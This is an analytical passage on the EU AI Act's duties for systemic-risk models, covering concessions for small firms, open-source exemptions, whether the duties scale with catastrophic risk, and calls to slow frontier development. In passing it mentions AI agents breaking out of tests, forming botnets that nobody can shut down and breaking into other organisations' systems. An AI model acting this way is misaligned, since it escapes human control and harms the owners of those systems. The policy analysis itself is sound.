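Suppose a company with 40 staff trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. All the duties of Article 55 apply to it. If it signs the Code of Practice, it can use the concessions that Samwald and colleagues wrote into the safety and security chapter for SMEs and small mid-caps:

- It may give less detail in its Model Report, as far as its size and capacity make this necessary.
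- One board member may oversee systemic risk instead of a committee.
- The board may review the risk management itself from time to time, so the company does not need an internal audit department.
- The AI Office may offer help with arranging outside evaluations and with giving researchers access to the model.

The chapter also allows small companies to be exempted from some reporting commitments. But they still cannot skip any of the four specified risks, use weaker safeguards or model security than a large company, or take longer to report a theft.

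The main reply to the charge that the Act scales duties to capacity is that, for systemic-risk models, it mostly scales the paperwork. A second reply is that small firms rarely train such models, because of the cost. At the chip speed used in the Commission's guidelines, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 17 million chip-hours, or €34 million at an assumed €2 per hour. If safety testing cost €2 million, it would add 6% to that bill. A company that can afford the training can also afford the tests, even if it has few employees, so headcount is a poor measure of its means.

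The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information about a model, but the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter lets small companies give less detail in it, without mentioning the model's risk. Another part of the chapter ties the level of detail to the systemic risk. These rules conflict when a small company has a very dangerous model. The AI Office should then follow the rule about risk, because the chapter says it should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

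The second reply depends on training staying expensive. By distilling a larger model, a 40-person company might match the most advanced models for a few million euros. Under the capability test, it would then have the full duties of Article 55, and €2 million of testing could cost as much as the training did. The company would have a dangerous model but little capacity to comply. The Act gives priority to the danger, which seems right, but the company would need practical help more than a shorter form.

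In its guidelines, the European Commission also promises some leniency to newcomers. It gives particular consideration to providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025 and were training or planning one at that time. This concession is based on inexperience rather than size, so a very large company can qualify.

### The open-source exemptions

Three provisions of the Act exempt open-source AI from some duties, and they cover different things.

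Article 2(12) excludes free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The exclusion changes very little, because the systems it covers are minimal-risk and have almost no duties anyway. Hacker, Kilian and Costas find that it removes only the duty to help staff understand AI. A volunteer who publishes a free chatbot must still design it so that people know they are talking to a machine.

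Article 53(2), the more important exemption, frees providers of open-source general-purpose models from two of the four basic duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities and preparing information for firms that build on the model. Article 54(6) frees those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission notes in its FAQ.

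According to the guidelines, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties because publication already provides much of the same information. Outsiders can see the model's parameters and read a description of its design and use. Legislators also hoped that open models would support research and economic growth. The duties on training data and copyright still apply because publication usually reveals little about the data or how the developer respected copyright.

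This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because parameters do not replace every document. Hacker, Kilian and Costas point out that a company building a high-risk system on an open model needs information about the model for its own compliance. One legal technology firm told them it had no real insight into how open models were trained. Publishing the parameters also doesn't reveal how much energy the training used, which providers of other models must document.

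They would therefore keep the exemption only for SMEs, so that large technology companies would have to supply this information even for open models. The proposal is sensible. Nobody should have to write down information that published parameters already provide. Where the parameters do not provide it, the only remaining reason for the exemption is the burden of supplying it, which a company with its own data centres can bear.

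### Which licences count

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. That alone does not earn the exemption. The licence must let people obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must also publish information about its architecture and use. This includes what the model can and cannot do and how to build it into a product. The guidelines also rule out payment, in a broad sense that includes advertising and personal data. The European Commission's conditions lead to results like these:

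| Terms of release | Does the model qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Modified versions must carry the same licence | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need a separate licence | No |
| No use in areas that pose a significant risk to public safety | Yes, if the restriction is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
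| Free download, with optional paid support or a premium version | Yes |
| Free use on the developer's website, which shows advertisements, but no download | No |
| Users must provide personal data that the developer does not need for security | No |

Some well-known "open" models fail this test. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, a kind of restriction the guidelines rule out.

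The conditions measure how free a model is rather than how dangerous it is. A research-only licence disqualifies a model from the exemption without making it any more harmful, and a fully free licence qualifies it even though more people can then use it for any purpose. Models below the systemic-risk class have no safety duties to waive, so this is not the serious flaw it would otherwise be.

The open-source exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) stop applying once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, no matter how open its licence is. The provider must produce all the required documents, appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU, and meet the four duties in Article 55.

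### A free model just below the threshold

A developer that publishes a free and open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has two duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. If the training had used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have eight duties, even though the model would be hardly more dangerous.

Any fixed threshold creates a jump of this kind, but the open-source exemption makes it larger. The exemption also removes the duty to prepare technical documentation, which would have helped the Commission decide whether to designate the model despite its lower compute. The Commission can still send the developer questions, and its staff can download the model and test it without asking for access, which they can't do with a closed model. They would need the time to do this, and the tests would come after release.

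Another firm can also push the model over the threshold by training it for a further 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. But this adds only 22% to the original compute, less than the third that normally makes a firm the provider of a modified model, and the original developer did not do the extra training. There may therefore be no firm with systemic-risk duties for the new version, unless the Commission finds that the modification changed the risk significantly.

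Providers below the threshold may go beyond their legal duties by signing and following the Code's commitments for systemic-risk models. A provider that plans to publish a nearly frontier-level model would be wise to run at least the main tests first, because it cannot act on the results after publication.

### An open model above the threshold

Companies have published models above the threshold, such as Llama 3.1 405B. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, ordering a recall or taking down the download page doesn't delete the copies people already have. Users can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests.

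The Code of Practice does not ban open-source releases. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature that can make a risk systemic. It requires safeguards that suit how the provider releases the model and that withstand attempts to remove them. It also suggests releasing a model in stages, for instance by withholding the parameters at first.

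For Halden, the invented company with the hacking model, this would probably rule out an open release. The filters and customer vetting that made Halden 2 safe enough to sell would not work once people ran the model on their own computers. To release it openly, Halden would have to make the model less capable of hacking, perhaps by leaving the relevant material out of its training data, and then show that users could not easily restore the ability.

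Under the Code's security rules, a provider must protect a model against theft until it publishes the parameters. The rules also exempt models weaker than one that people can download, so a company that publishes a very strong model frees competitors with weaker models from their security commitments.

### Is openness worth the risk?

Small firms can adapt open models without paying a large provider or depending on its decisions, and researchers can study them in ways that a company might not allow on its own servers. The companies that Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed widely regarded open models as important for innovation, though they complained that they knew little about how the models were trained.

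These benefits are mostly available later as well, whereas a mistaken release is permanent. Suppose that keeping a new model on its developer's servers for six months costs society €5 million a month in lost benefits, or €30 million in all. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, that six months of supervised use would reveal it half the time, and that it would cause €10 billion of harm if the model were already public. Waiting then avoids an expected harm of:

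0.01 × 0.5 × €10 billion = €50 million

Waiting is worth it in this case. If the chance of a hidden danger is only 0.1%, waiting avoids €5 million of expected harm, and the developer should publish at once. The figures are invented, but they show that the case for caution depends on how likely the model is to have a dangerous ability that nobody has found. That is why it is reasonable to treat open models lightly below the systemic-risk class and strictly within it.

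The risk added by releasing a model openly also depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is public, withholding a second one prevents little harm and deprives people of its benefits. The most important decision is therefore whether to release the first open model with a dangerous ability, and the Code leaves that decision to the model's provider.

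## Whether the duties are scaled to the risk of catastrophe

Some critics think the AI Act should weigh most heavily on the few models that could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a swarm of AI agents that nobody can shut down. Their argument has three premises:

1. Duties should rise with expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.
2. Some general-purpose models carry a small chance of extreme harm.
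3. That harm would be so great that, even multiplied by a small chance, it exceeds the expected harm from other AI.

If all this is true, providers of these models should have the heaviest duties in the Act, and those duties should keep getting heavier as the models become more dangerous.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the probability and size of the harms. Suppose a biased hiring tool costs 10,000 people a year €5,000 each in lost pay, or €50 million in all. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing €1 trillion in damage has an expected annual harm of €100 million, twice as much. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is €10 million, less than the hiring tool's.

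Nobody has measured the probability in the second premise. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Nothing like this has ever happened, and Amodei's company has a stake in the rules.

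The first premise needs a qualification, because a duty is worth imposing only if it lowers the risk. An enormous danger that no precaution could reduce might justify a ban but would not justify more testing.

How far the Act follows this argument depends on what triggers the duties, which harms they target, whether they increase with the severity of the harm, whether the Act ever requires a provider to stop, and where the strongest sanctions apply.

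### What triggers the duties

Article 55 applies to models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. Capability is a reasonable guide to how much damage a model could do, but a poorer guide to how likely that damage is, which also depends on the safeguards and on who has access. Still, a model stays in this class even if its provider has a small workforce or releases it under an open licence, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

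The other part of the trigger, placing a model on the EU market, has little to do with danger. The duties fall only on providers that do this, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers. A company that keeps its most dangerous model to itself may therefore be outside the Act, though lawyers dispute this. An unreleased model can still do damage, for example if it is running as an agent and breaks out of a test.

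Hacker and colleagues also worry that the compute threshold misses smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while covering compute-intensive models that few organisations rely on. They accept that a threshold is practical, because companies know clearly whether they are covered and regulators can concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble.

### Which harms the duties target

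The Act does better on catastrophic risk. Recital 110 includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among its examples of systemic risk, and all four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess could lead to a catastrophe. The Code also lists features that make a risk more serious, which according to Hacker and colleagues include how fast the harm unfolds, whether its effects compound, how hard it is to reverse, and "asymmetric impact", meaning that a few people or events can do disproportionate damage. These features fit an epidemic or a botnet much better than they fit a biased hiring tool.

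But the recital is not binding and the Code is voluntary. The binding text requires only a "significant" impact, so Article 55 does not distinguish between a risk that could kill 50 people and one that could kill 50 million.

The Act's duties also apply to one model at a time, whereas Amodei's scenario involves many agents acting together. If all the agents run on one company's model, that company can reasonably foresee what a swarm of them might do and has to assess it. But if they run on models from five companies, each company could assess its own model properly without anyone assessing what the agents might do together.

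### Whether the duties grow with the danger

Article 55 imposes the same four duties on the provider of every model in the systemic-risk class. A mediocre chatbot that took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train would be in this class unless its provider rebutted the presumption. So would a model that took 10^27 FLOP and can break into a power grid without help, and the maximum fine would be the same for both. The Act divides AI systems more finely, into four classes, so a spam filter and a hiring tool fall into different ones.

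The duties do scale with risk to some extent. A general duty to assess and reduce risks demands more of a provider whose model is dangerous, since that model takes more work to make safe. Article 56 also requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, and the Code requires more safeguards as a model rises through the provider's risk tiers. However, the Code leaves the provider to decide what a more dangerous model requires, while it sets out fairly exactly when a provider may do less, for instance because a model resembles one already judged safe.

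Two groups of independent advisers to the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, have called for requirements that rise more clearly with risk. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends that lower-risk applications move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or "difficult-to-reverse" deployments get stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. The Commission already considers autonomy when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the Code takes reversibility into account. But once a model is in that class, neither autonomy nor reversibility changes what Article 55 requires.

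The statement leaves unclear how strict the duties should be at the highest level of risk. It calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI, but also recommends a proportionate approach. If safety is an absolute prerequisite, no benefit can outweigh a shortfall in it, but proportionality always involves such weighing. The two are compatible only if regulators first set a level of danger that nobody may exceed and then apply proportionality below it. The Act does not set such a level for models.

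The Act prescribes paperwork in more detail for high-risk systems than for systemic-risk models. Articles 9 to 15 specify the records, logs and instructions that a hiring tool needs, and from 2 December 2027 certain deployers of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use one. According to Uuk, the Commission has drafted a template for this assessment, which deployers will have to use once it is final. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess their risks but prescribes no form for the assessment.

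This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the amount of detail in a rule is a poor guide to the cost of following it. The Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance for an average high-risk system would cost at most €14,500, including the conformity check. Protecting a frontier model against a team of professional hackers surely costs far more. The difference in detail matters more for enforcement, because an official can see at once that a hiring tool keeps no logs, but needs experts to show that a company's risk assessment was too shallow.

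### Whether anything obliges a provider to stop

Some AI software used for safety in lifts needs an independent assessment before sale, but even the most capable language model can go on sale without anyone's approval. This difference makes some sense, because engineers know how lifts fail and have long-established standards for them, while an approval body for frontier models would have to work out its criteria as it went along. But that uncertainty is also a reason for caution, and it would not prevent a simpler rule, such as giving the AI Office a few weeks to read the full safety report before release.

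The Code bars a provider from continuing with development or release while a risk is unacceptable. This is the nearest thing to a stop rule, but it relies on limits that the provider sets for itself.

The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled is strong when people can already use the model. It is less useful when the model is still in training or someone has stolen a copy. The Commission could perhaps argue that the "mitigation measures" in *Article 93* include a pause in training, but the article does not mention one.

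### Von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea of a slowdown in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She warned of AI-enabled hacking and of models that improve themselves, and said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

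The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that they had time to make the models safe, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. He also asked Washington for an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking it. In July, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for some way to pace development.

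The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) makes a modest practical proposal to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts". Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (2026) reports that von der Leyen set no date and named no companies. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer work on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners.

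It is odd for a regulator that can withdraw models to offer to support the industry's own efforts. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei asked for has been EU law since August 2025. This is true of adversarial testing, security and incident reports. But Article 55 does not require a company to improve its models more slowly, so a slowdown would need either voluntary agreement or a new law. It also does not require a company to give outside evaluators a desk, a company laptop and freedom to publish, as Amodei has promised to do at Anthropic.

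Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a credible plan for a system that cannot be shown to remain under meaningful human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Crider has a point, because a regulator that adopts a company's language may also adopt its view of which dangers matter. But the idea could still be right, and a company asking for slower progress is at least not asking for weaker rules.

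### Where the strongest sanctions lie

The fine for skipping safety tests on a frontier model is capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the same as for never checking a hiring tool for bias. The cap for a prohibited practice is 7%.

The AI Office can also act more forcefully against some AI systems than against the models inside them. According to the compliance website *EU AI Act penalties*, when a company builds a system on its own model, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Article 101, on fines for model providers, mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate for them. To fine a model provider, the European Commission must also find that it acted intentionally or negligently.

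Fines for model providers suit catastrophic risk in one respect, because they apply to a breach whether or not harm follows. The Commission can therefore fine a company for careless testing before anything goes wrong. A fine after a catastrophe would come too late, because the maximum for the same company, €600 million, is 0.06% of a €1 trillion loss.

Compensation has the same limit. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI to nuclear power, for which a 1957 US law caps accident liability at the most the industry can insure. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. The EU lacks even a scheme like this for AI, because it dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

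The Act's strongest sanction, withdrawal from the market, applies to dangerous models and can cost a large provider more than any fine. But it is discretionary, and the Commission has never used it. A company deciding how much to spend on safety would probably give more weight to a heavy fine it expected to receive.

### A break-even sum

Even where duties are imperfectly scaled, they may be worth having. Suppose that meeting them costs C, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and that the duties reduce the chance of it, p, by a fraction r. They pay for themselves if:

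p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

Suppose compliance costs €10 million per model, a catastrophe would cause a loss of €1 trillion, and the duties cut the chance of it by a tenth. The duties break even if the model's chance of causing the catastrophe without them is €10 million / (0.1 × €1 trillion), or 1 in 10,000. If the chance is higher, the duties are worth their cost.

All the figures are invented, so it is useful to vary them. The €300 billion loss is in the range of Amodei's botnet forecast.

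| What changes | Cost | Loss | Cut in the chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €10 million | €1 trillion | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Higher cost | €100 million | €1 trillion | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Smaller loss | €10 million | €300 billion | 10% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Larger loss | €10 million | €10 trillion | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Less effective duties | €10 million | €1 trillion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
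| More effective duties | €10 million | €1 trillion | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Least favourable figures together | €100 million | €300 billion | 1% | 1 in 30 |
| Most favourable figures together | €10 million | €10 trillion | 50% | 1 in 500,000 |

Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 could therefore reasonably support or oppose the duties, depending on the other figures. The least certain figure is probably how far the duties lower that chance, because nobody has measured how much a risk assessment or an outside test reduces the danger. A company could meet every duty on paper and be hardly any safer, in which case the €10 million would buy very little protection.

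The cost should also include any delay. If the duties delay a useful model by a month and society loses €90 million in benefits as a result, the total cost is €100 million and the break-even chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

The same calculation shows why companies may do too little on their own. A company worth €200 billion cannot lose more than that, however much damage it causes. For its shareholders, the break-even chance is therefore 1 in 2,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the true chance is 1 in 5,000, the precautions are worthwhile for society but not for the company. Stanciuc reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against a slowdown on the grounds that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. Competition does punish a company whose products harm its customers, but it protects much less against losses larger than the company could pay for.

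A package of duties can be worth its cost overall even if some parts of it are not. Suppose the first €2 million, spent on basic tests and security, cuts the chance of catastrophe by 8%, and the other €8 million cuts it by only 2% more. The first part breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 40,000, and the second if it is 1 in 2,500. At a chance of 1 in 5,000, the whole package is worth its cost, but regulators should drop the second part.

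Courts sometimes reason in a similar way about ordinary accidents. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the owners at fault, even though many tugboats had no radio, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. That calculation was easier than the one for AI because the price of a radio and the danger of storms were well known.

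### Too light, too heavy or aimed at the wrong harms

People who think the duties are too light for the danger can point to most of the evidence above. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear power in Japan, which found that regulation before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, so that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. A company that designs its own tests and sets its own pass marks could easily overlook such facts without meaning to.

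One reply is that the AI Office's small evaluation unit is not ready to do more, and that a rushed approval could do more harm than no approval if it officially endorsed a dangerous model. This is a good objection to requiring approval soon, but it doesn't change how dangerous the models are. If the break-even sum is roughly right, hiring more evaluators would be cheap.

Another reply is that European rules achieve little because the leading developers are elsewhere. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics raised this after von der Leyen's speech. But the EU can set conditions for selling to its large market, and the safety work a company does for Europe also protects people elsewhere. The objection is much stronger for a model that its developer never sells in Europe.

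Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders, according to Uuk. The open letter of November 2026 asks the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. An international agreement on common rules would weaken the argument that strict duties merely drive development to other countries.

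Industry groups have the opposite complaint, that the Act imposes real costs to guard against speculative catastrophes. CCIA Europe commissioned the study by Ebers that found the Act insufficiently risk-based. In *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), the association warned of overregulation and unjustified costs, called for a compute threshold based on "tangible evidence", and advised other countries not to copy the Act without careful thought.

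Part of the complaint is out of date, because the Code now specifies which systemic risks providers must assess, as CCIA wanted. AI agents have also broken into other organisations' systems since then, which makes loss of control less speculative, though a hack is far less serious than a trillion-euro disaster. Good evidence of the danger must come partly from the tests that the duties require, so it makes little sense to wait for that evidence before requiring the tests.

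The objection to speculation is sound when the break-even calculation is used carelessly. If someone assumes a loss of €1,000 trillion, the duties are worth their cost even if the chance of that loss is only 1 in 10 million. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10 million from one in a billion, so almost any duty would pass the test. Regulators can guard against this by requiring a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and some evidence that a model can carry out the steps. The Act's requirement of "reasonably foreseeable" harm allows for this, and the scenarios in the Code serve a similar purpose.

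Hacker and colleagues hold a third view, that the Code concentrates on catastrophe at the expense of rights. Harms such as discrimination may be more likely now and may affect many vulnerable people, but giving them equal weight would have made providers' costs harder to predict. That reason concerns what firms can bear and is unrelated to how much harm discrimination does.

Ranking risks by expected harm doesn't always put catastrophe first either. As the hiring example showed, a moderate harm to thousands of people every year can outweigh a disaster that is unlikely enough. Anyone who uses expected harm to defend heavy duties for frontier models also has to accept heavy duties elsewhere when the same calculation supports them.

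Defenders of the Code reply that the Act already protects rights through its bans and its rules for high-risk systems, so the model rules can concentrate on dangers that those miss. This division is sensible, but it works only if both parts are in force. The duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so until then a provider that leaves discrimination out of its risk assessment leaves a gap. The conflict between protecting rights and preventing catastrophe is also smaller than it sounds, since an epidemic would violate the right to life on a huge scale. The two kinds of harm mostly compete for the AI Office's staff time.

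The case that the duties are too light is most convincing for the few models at the top of the class. For models just above the threshold, industry is probably right that some of the work adds little.

### The rival aims behind the scale

The legislators also had other aims, which help explain many of the oddities. They based the Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market, and modelled much of it on product safety law. Such laws apply when a product reaches the market, and their typical remedies are withdrawal and recall. This approach suits products such as toasters and lifts, which are harmless until somebody uses them, much better than it suits a model that may be dangerous during training. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the same origins may explain why a systemic risk must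 affect "the Union market".

Fundamental rights help to explain the fines. Legislators regard social scoring and emotion recognition at work as wrong in themselves, so the 7% ceiling reflects how strongly they condemn these practices more than how much damage they expect from them. The Omnibus did not change this purpose. A recital in the Council of the European Union's negotiating text for the Omnibus describes the Act's rules for AI systems as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention catastrophe separately.

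Concern about competitiveness creates pressure for lighter duties. The amended Article 1, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists support for innovation among the Act's contents, especially for smaller companies. Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), which called for pacing the frontier, also called kickstarting the economy "our number one priority" and credited the Commission's 12 simplification packages with cutting administrative burdens by about €17 billion a year.

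Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that it was ironic for von der Leyen to praise guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate. The criticism fits the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed, but applies poorly to the systemic-risk rules, because the Omnibus left Article 55 unchanged. The reform therefore shifted the Act's focus toward catastrophic risk, at least for now, because it delayed much of the protection against everyday harms and kept the duties for the most capable models.

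Safety and competitiveness do not always conflict. *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), a statement from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, calls for faster use of AI and for reliability and trustworthiness to be Europe's defining strengths. Competing on safety may work when the buyer benefits from it, as a hospital does when it chooses safer diagnostic software. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because a customer gains almost nothing by choosing a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger start an epidemic.

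Von der Leyen also argued that Europe can draw the greatest value from frontier AI without developing it. If the EU follows this strategy, it has less reason to keep the duties light for European developers, although stricter rules could still delay European companies' access to the best models. But a region that mostly buys its AI may lose the ability to judge it. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, warned that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the expertise needed to evaluate AI systems. The Commission's ethics and science advisers likewise want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. The AI Office would need that ability before it could set its own limits on danger instead of checking those that providers choose.
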